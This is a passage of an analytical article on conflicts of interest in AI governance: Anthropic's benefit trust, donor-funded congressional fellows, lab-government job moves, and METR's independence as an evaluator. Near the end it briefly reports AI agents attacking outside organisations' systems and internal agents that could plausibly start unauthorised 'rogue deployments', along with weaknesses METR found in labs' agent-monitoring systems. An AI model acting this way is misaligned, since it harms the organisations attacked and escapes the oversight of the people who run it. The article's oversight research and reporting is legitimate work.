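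The founders' own special share, held by a company called Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders together. The final prospectus exempts the election of the trust's directors, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. The trust therefore picks its own directors and the founders can pick the rest, so public investors cannot elect anyone without the founders' agreement.

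Suppose a new model did badly in a safety test and Dario Amodei wanted to release it anyway. The trustees could not forbid the release. They also could not dismiss him, because their authority covers only who sits on the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains. They could replace their directors with people more willing to stop the release or change the chief executive, but this would work only if they acted in time and the new directors voted as they hoped.

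The trust could also lose its powers, because a large enough supermajority of stockholders has been able from the start to change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic planned for the required supermajority to grow as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could assess this provision without the thresholds, which Anthropic had not published, and that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach them.

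The arrangements for Anthropic's stock market listing shifted power towards people inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus on his blog, thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters like this through a separate class of stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Some of the people with a say over the trust's future may therefore also become large donors to AI safety groups. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain real control of Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

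### Who has served on the trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The board had four members around that time, including both Amodei siblings and Muehlhauser. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company.

| Trustee | Main post while on the trust | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023– |
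| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023–2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023–January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US; later chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023–January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025– |
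| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment (until July 2026) | January–August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | 2026– |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard | October 2026– |

All of the first five trustees had links to Open Philanthropy. Matheny had founded CSET with its money, and he could spend its 2023 grants to RAND at his discretion. Bahl's charity, which runs health programmes in poor countries, had received over $100 million from it. Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent organisation. Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, including time as chief of staff. Christiano was linked to Open Philanthropy through his advisory role and his marriage.

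These trustees could not profit from Anthropic's shares, but some of them depended on a funder whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. This matters little in Bahl's case, because Bahl's work on deworming and clean water has nothing to do with AI rules. It matters more in Matheny's, because he was advising Congress on AI at the time. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed his seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee", which does not address the question of loyalty. He left the seat after a few months.

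More recent trustees come from outside effective altruism, but at least one has ties to its funding. Fontaine's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has received several Open Philanthropy grants for work on the dangers of advanced AI. One of these grants, made in 2020, went specifically to its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The newest trustee is Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

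According to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits, but are paid for their time. This pay is a direct tie to the lab, but a weak one, because it does not rise with the share price.

Cuéllar is the only trustee who later joined Anthropic's staff. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky was a scholar there. He also co-led a California working group on frontier AI, whose 2025 study informed SB 53, a state law that makes large developers report on their safety standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. When he became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said he would leave Carnegie in July to lead two programmes at Stanford. But in August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino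 Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He manages the company's relations with governments and reports to Daniela Amodei. Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts*, calls him the company's "global face".

SB 53 became law before Cuéllar had any post at Anthropic, so his later job there is poor evidence that his advice to California was biased. The job is more relevant to the trust's independence. He helped oversee the company on the public's behalf for about seven months, then went straight into a senior job working for the people he had overseen. The bar on financial stakes applies to sitting trustees and did not prevent this move. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason not to annoy management.

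### What the seats buy and what they cost

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that people without a financial stake should have power when safety and profit conflict. It expects the trustees to stay out of everyday business and focus on rare, extreme decisions. For instance, they could make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Outside critics usually learn about a dangerous model only once it is on sale, but directors can ask for the test results beforehand and vote on what to do. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone therefore has a good reason to want a board seat, even at a company they would prefer didn't exist.

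In November 2023, Toner, D'Angelo and two other OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and Toner was leaving the board. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not keep him out against the opposition of staff and investors. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors, which is slower, and they would face employees who have formal votes and can also resign.

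The drawbacks mainly affect the trustees' and directors' other work. The head of a think tank who is also a trustee will learn things about Anthropic that he cannot publish, and his researchers may hesitate to criticise the company. This would hardly matter in a larger field, where others could criticise it instead. But in autumn 2023 the organisations best equipped to find fault with Anthropic's safety plans included Open Philanthropy, RAND, ARC and CSET. Open Philanthropy's governance officer sat on Anthropic's board. RAND's chief executive, who had also founded CSET, was on Anthropic's trust, as was ARC's founder. They may all have been willing to criticise Anthropic, but outsiders could not tell whether they were silent because they approved or because they were being tactful.

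Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network in Washington reflected a strategy of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He said the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had done much the same. Open Philanthropy did intend to place people in policy jobs, but the marriages and shared houses are harder to explain as part of a strategy.

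Anthropic has since looked for trustees outside this network, which has made the trust more independent of it but left the trust with less expertise. After Cuéllar left, Kingston thought the three remaining trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but loss of control over AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Many of those who know most about loss of control have worked for the labs, taken Open Philanthropy's money or married someone who did, so it is hard to find an expert on that danger who has no ties to the network.

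## How did people with these ties come to work in government?

Governments, like Anthropic's trust, are short of AI experts, and congressional offices and federal agencies in Washington often borrow them. An outside organisation may pay a specialist to work in a congressional office for a year, or a university or nonprofit may lend an employee to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Other people have changed jobs, moving between AI labs and government.

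The two kinds of staff loan differ in who pays and whose rules apply, though press accounts tend to treat them as one. A congressional fellow does public work while a private funder pays the salary. An agency that borrows someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 may reimburse the person's employer for the salary, and in the best-documented AI case the agency did.

### Fellowships in Congress

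The House of Representatives has banned private funding of its official work since 1977. According to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), the commission behind the ban decided that it was improper for a company or anyone else to pay for House business. As an exception, an office may accept a fellow whose salary comes from outside if the programme mainly educates the fellow and gives special interests no undue advantage.

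The sponsor runs and pays for the programme. The member of Congress decides whether to take a particular fellow, and the member's office assigns and supervises the work. Horizon's placements last 6 to 12 months, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, though in 2023 fellows and their hosts could extend them for another year.

The main safeguard is a limit on what fellows may work on. Under the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), an office should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with. In the committee's example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. But the Ethics Committee concedes that the House technically cannot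 enforce its rules against people it does not employ.

The Senate requires more paperwork. Under its Rule 41 (U.S. Senate, *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*), anyone who works there full-time for more than 90 days in a year on outside pay must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must report who pays the fellow, and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. According to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational. Fellows above a pay threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must file financial disclosures, but they are exempt from the prompt reports of share trades that senior Senate staff must make. A fellow who owns shares in a lab could therefore trade them without promptly reporting it.

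Compliance has been poor. Stretton's organisation, the Project On Government Oversight, reviewed 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's pay (*Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*). Only half of the 26 fellows that the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. The House required no such reports. These figures predate Horizon, so they don't show whether its fellows filed.

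Even a complete form would name the sponsor but not the sponsor's donors. POGO cites an institute that sent four fellows to Congress and listed itself as their funder, as the rules required. The institute's own sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Similarly, a form that names Horizon would not mention Moskovitz.

It is unclear how the limit on fellows' duties applies to AI. According to POGO, the Senate rule bars fellows from working on any subject in which the company or industry that pays for them has an interest. On a narrow reading, Horizon's fellows may help write AI bills, because Horizon is a nonprofit that sells no AI. A broad reading would trace Horizon's funding through Good Ventures to Moskovitz, who has a stake in Anthropic, and would bar the fellows from working on AI, the subject they were recruited for. Stretton takes the broad view. His organisation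 has sponsored congressional fellows and makes them agree not to work on anything that would benefit it.

### Loans to federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the government's personnel office, presents it as a way to fill jobs for which agencies struggle to recruit. A loan from a think tank would go roughly like this:

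1. The agency decides that it needs someone and checks that the think tank is eligible. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities.
2. The think tank must already have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position, so it cannot hire someone just to pass them on the next week.
3. The agency, the think tank and the employee sign an agreement that sets out the duties, the pay and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply.
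4. The person joins the agency on detail, which means staying on the think tank's staff, or takes a temporary federal appointment.
5. The two organisations negotiate the cost. The agency may cover all, some or none of it, and the side that benefits more should normally pay the larger share.
6. The loan lasts up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Afterwards the person can return to the old job or a comparable one.

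Borrowed staff are allowed to lead projects but not to review federal employees' performance. OPM also tells agencies not to offer them permanent posts, because the programme is not meant as a way to change careers.

The right to return protects the employee but also creates a tie. Someone who expects to be back at a think tank in two years has a reason not to upset its main donor, even if the government pays their salary in the meantime.

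Politico wrote that the 1970 act lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, as did the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The 1970 act does not appear to cover fellowships on Capitol Hill. It applies to loans of staff to a "Federal agency". The statute's definition, published on govinfo, lists executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The personnel office may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with those listed. Congressional fellowships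 therefore seem to rest on each chamber's own rules, so tightening the act would not affect Horizon's fellows in the Senate.

| | House fellowship | Senate fellowship | Agency loan, on detail | Agency loan, by appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the person | Outside body | Outside body | University or nonprofit | Federal agency, temporarily |
| Who pays the salary | Outside body | Outside body | Usually the university or nonprofit | Federal agency |
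| Who refunds it | Nobody | Nobody | Agency refunds all, some or none | Not needed |
| Record of who pays | No report required | Supervisor's reports to the Senate | Written agreement, which the agency keeps | Written agreement, which the agency keeps |

### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since then, because the number was still "in flux". Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That was about four times the first grant.

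The placements were in offices important to AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

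Of the fellows in the article, the one from OpenAI had the closest link to a lab. Politico did not report whether this person still owned any part of the company. If so, the tie was direct, because a licensing law could have changed the fellow's own wealth. Otherwise, the remaining ties were loyalty to former colleagues and perhaps the hope of going back.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Politico that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said that Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that Open Philanthropy took no active part even then in screening, training or placing fellows.

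An Open Philanthropy web document from August 2022 is in some tension with the denials about screening. It said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that Open Philanthropy valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This would have told applicants what the funder cared about, though it falls well short of a test of belief.

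The offices gave Politico different answers. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator makes his own decisions and puts consumers before industry. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and worked mostly on biotechnology. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under its policy staff on the committee's own priorities. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not reply.

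Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that any of them wrote a particular rule. Two fellows attended the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. A fellow can have a lot of influence in a small office where nobody else understands the subject, even though the senator makes the formal decisions. It is unclear from this evidence whether the resulting bills differed from those the senators would have written with other advisers.

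Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other bodies also pay for technical fellows, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But these older programmes have had the same problem as Horizon's. One of the association's partners, the American Nuclear Society, paid a fellow $60,000 in a year when he worked on an energy bill in the Senate. The society endorsed the bill, and POGO judged that its members would probably have benefited from it.

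David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the House's Office of Congressional Ethics, had a different objection. He told Politico that paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy and the labs. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly separate foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts. Horizon's website did list its fellows and their backgrounds, which is how Politico knew about the one from OpenAI, but information about Horizon's funding was missing, and the Senate's forms do not cover it.

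The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) still lists Horizon as a science and technology programme, among many other sponsors. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Many fellows have received job offers from the offices that hosted them, so a placement of a year or less can lead to a career in government.

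The spread across parties makes it less likely that Horizon works for one side in Congress. It is weaker evidence that the programme doesn't favour the labs, since a donor seeking influence would also want friends in both parties. The fellows' public disagreements are stronger evidence, because a programme built to deliver one message would probably not have recruited people who argue against it.

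### Matheny, Buchanan and Senator Cruz's letters

Jason Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, after founding CSET and before running RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used freedom-of-information records to show that he brought in Ben Buchanan under the 1970 act. Buchanan, then director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, was to help write the administration's AI policies.

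Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. According to these records, taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, even though Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money. A Horizon fellow in the Senate depended far more on private money, because the fellow's whole salary came from outside the government.

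Buchanan still had a weak, indirect tie to Anthropic. The think tank that had lent him relied on a single donor, Moskovitz, who had joined Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic was then a small start-up with nothing on sale, and an adviser would have needed great foresight to shape policy for its benefit.

The stronger concern is about who gets hired. Matheny needed an AI specialist and chose Buchanan, a senior colleague from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded. Buchanan may well have been the best candidate, as few people in 2021 knew both AI and national security. But when officials recruit from organisations that one donor built, that donor's priorities reach government without anyone giving an instruction. The Washington Examiner similarly argues that CSET's donors need not have dictated anything for their preferences to gain influence, because donors often pick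 people who already agree with them.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The article connects his work on chip export controls with Anthropic's later support for them, but a company's support for a policy in 2025 is weak evidence of why an official favoured it in 2022.

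Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had raised the matter in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that there were "reasonable concerns" that borrowed AI staff were serving their organisations' funders instead of the public, and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" to hold back competition.

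The first claim describes a real risk, because borrowed staff have employers who have donors. The second goes much further than Buchanan's case supports. A university lent him to the government, which covered his pay, and the only link to an AI company was a donor's investment.

The letters have had little visible effect. Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him more power to pursue the complaint. Yet the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the government's continually updated edition of the rules, showed no amendments after 2012 as of its June 2026 update. Cruz's office did not respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment that spring.

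A think tank whose work officials trust can also affect policy without lending staff to the government, and no rule about borrowed staff would cover that. In October 2023, Matheny, who was then running RAND, told an internal meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner.

### Moves between the labs and governments

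People who change jobs outright have no old post to return to, but they may still own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a company they oversee.

In April 2024 Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust, and the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced models. He had held no stake in Anthropic as a trustee, but he went from helping oversee the company to helping run an institute that would test its models, and he knew many of the people whose work it would judge. Few candidates with his technical knowledge would have lacked such connections.

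Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, left a year later and joined Anthropic in 2025. In August 2024, while she was director, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Both companies signed at the same time, so it is hard to see the agreements as a favour to her future employer. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic in 2025.

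As with Carlsmith and Cuéllar, the later job is weak evidence about the earlier work, because a lab has good reason to hire a capable regulator who was never lenient with it. A pattern of such moves can worry the public more, because once several officials from one administration have joined the same company, those still in government can see that it is a likely employer.

Britain has similar cases. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI. His investment was a direct tie to the company until he gave it up, though he had published an essay that spring calling for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down. The taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

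Sunak left office in July 2024 and stayed in Parliament. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. As prime minister he had said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and had relied on the labs to voluntarily let his institute test their models. His case doesn't fit well with some critics' view that safety advocates and Anthropic work together to obtain strict rules. It better fits a more ordinary worry, that companies reward former ministers who were easy to deal with, but the 15 months between the jobs and his plan to donate the pay make even that hard to establish.

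## Are the outside evaluators independent of the labs they assess?

Laws and company pledges have begun to give outside evaluators a formal role in overseeing AI. California has a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who would check that the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House accord that lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the one-page text does not explain how such reviews should work.

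Legislators cannot test an unreleased model themselves. If an evaluator is too lenient with a lab, legislators and everyone else who relies on its report will repeat the mistake.

### The charge against METR

Days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass published a post on X that has had millions of views. Bass (2026) argued that METR's funders depend on Anthropic shares, and that METR therefore cannot risk publishing anything that would seriously hurt the company. He called for a congressional investigation. The New York Post made the same charge that month. Protos reported Bass's claims but said it had not evaluated whether they were true.

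Bass traces a chain from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving to METR's budget, and from there to METR's findings. The start of this chain is well documented, although Bass's figure of more than $7 billion is right only if Moskovitz and Tuna held the largest stake Forbes considers possible.

Bass claims that Good Ventures Foundation holds these shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. Moskovitz's statement supports the claim that the foundation holds them, but no public filing confirms it. The claim that they make up most of the portfolio was probably wrong when Bass wrote it. Adding the largest possible stake, at the May 2026 valuation, to the $10.1 billion that the foundation last reported would make Anthropic about 43% of the total. Using the smaller estimate would make it about a fifth. At November's offer price, the largest possible stake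 would be more than half of the total.

Nobody disputes that Good Ventures funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, but it is less clear whether money from either one reaches METR. METR's published list of donors includes the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose original donors outsiders cannot see. METR's confidentiality policy also covers funding, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some of Moskovitz's money may therefore reach METR, but Bass inferred this link and the public record does not establish it.

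Bass also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's published policies contradict this. It accepts no money from AI companies and, according to Protos, states in its conflict policy that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company.

Bass's post does not mention a more direct and better documented financial tie between METR and an Anthropic shareholder. METR acknowledges support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant from Jaan Tallinn, whose investment company owns Anthropic shares. The grant consisted of $120,000 plus a matching pledge of $428,000. The total is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026 for the previous six months, and METR could lose it without much trouble.

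Bass's account of dependence on one fortune better fits the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another organization he criticizes. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors do not control its reporting. Tarbell doesn't evaluate models, so its funding has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound.

### What METR refuses and what it still accepts

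METR's first large funding came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. METR's share was about $17 million of a $38 million package with RAND, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Protos doubled a more recent six-month figure of $71 million to get an annual figure of $142 million. This is misleading because commitments can cover several years and the next six months may bring in much less.

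METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

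The stricter rule could cost METR a lot in donations. Anthropic's staff and founders have pledged very large sums to charity, and METR is the kind of organisation that many of them would want to support. But the rule may not cover some gifts made through pooled funds. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a fund whose managers later decide on their own to support METR, the money comes from a lab employee but not at her direction. Longview, one of METR's supporters, is also among the advisers that Transformer expects to handle donations from Anthropic's staff.

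The labs give METR free access to their models and "significant free tokens", the units of text they normally charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they partly subsidise its ordinary work. If a lab stopped supplying them, METR would need to find the money elsewhere. Losing access to unreleased models would be worse, because METR could not replace it with donors' money.

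SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Ajeya Cotra, the former Open Philanthropy grantmaker whose husband was once an Anthropic trustee, now works at METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but concludes that it is not a meaningful check. He argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it has over the company lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last objection would apply to any evaluator that works by invitation, even one whose staff had no social ties to Anthropic.

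METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant reports. Readers can then learn about the friendships, but they still have to guess how much the friendships affected the reports.

### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

METR once said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had consisted of informal pilots. Its current arrangement at Anthropic goes much further.

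Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR in September 2026, but the two sides still had to settle who would control the results. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The labs worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

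Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

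On 15 October Anthropic published terms that were better for METR than earlier talks had suggested. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

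Under these terms, if METR found that Anthropic had released a model before finishing a promised safety test, METR could publish that finding without Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic deleted a paragraph, saying it described the model's architecture, METR could tell readers that a paragraph had been deleted and that it considered the deletion unjustified.

Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.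 A new evaluator therefore has to satisfy the company it is reviewing before it can publish freely, and it might soften its first report to do so.

Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It expects them to be independent, for instance by owning no Anthropic shares and taking none of its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, is an odd fit for that standard because it is the AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm that is a commercial partner of Anthropic and helps clients adopt Claude. This tie is closer to an ordinary business conflict of interest than anything documented about METR, and it has attracted much less attention.

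### What METR has published about Anthropic and OpenAI

If Bass were right, METR would avoid criticizing Anthropic and would probably be harder on OpenAI, in which Moskovitz's nonprofit has no known stake. The table lists METR's main published assessments of the two labs from October 2025 to October 2026.

| Date | Lab | What METR examined | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models | Agreed that the risk was very low |
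| March 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low, but called several supporting claims weak |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Internal systems for monitoring AI agents, over three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Risk report's section on automated research | Evidence inadequate, though the risk was very low |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face, with Redwood Research | An account of how the agents behaved and worked together |
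| October 2026 | Anthropic | August risk report's section on misalignment | Doubts about the method, though the risk was low |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Internal systems for monitoring AI agents, over three weeks, with Redwood | A number of new vulnerabilities |

The May review is the hardest to reconcile with Bass's theory. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that AI could speed up AI research dangerously well before automating it completely, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked.

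METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have had little reason to publish this.

METR published a fifth review of Anthropic's risk arguments on 5 November. Bass could reply that the first four all reached reassuring conclusions, and that investors care more about the conclusion than about the quality of a survey. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise summed up the October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. A timid evaluator would produce this pattern, but so would an honest one assessing models that posed little risk. Telling the two apart would require a model that METR had good grounds to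 call dangerous.

The first of those reviews also shows how small the field is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had four main authors, including Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy.

METR spent three weeks on each of the two labs' monitoring systems and reported new weaknesses in both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, but none controlled the text.

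The record looks uneven only on investigations of incidents. Claude models have also broken into outside organisations' systems this year, but METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no separate investigation of those break-ins like the one it carried out at OpenAI. This may simply reflect which company asked for an investigation, and METR's work inside Anthropic could still produce one.

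The OpenAI investigation provides the clearest sign of pressure on METR's judgement. The researchers were due to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry that a report that went badly for OpenAI might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

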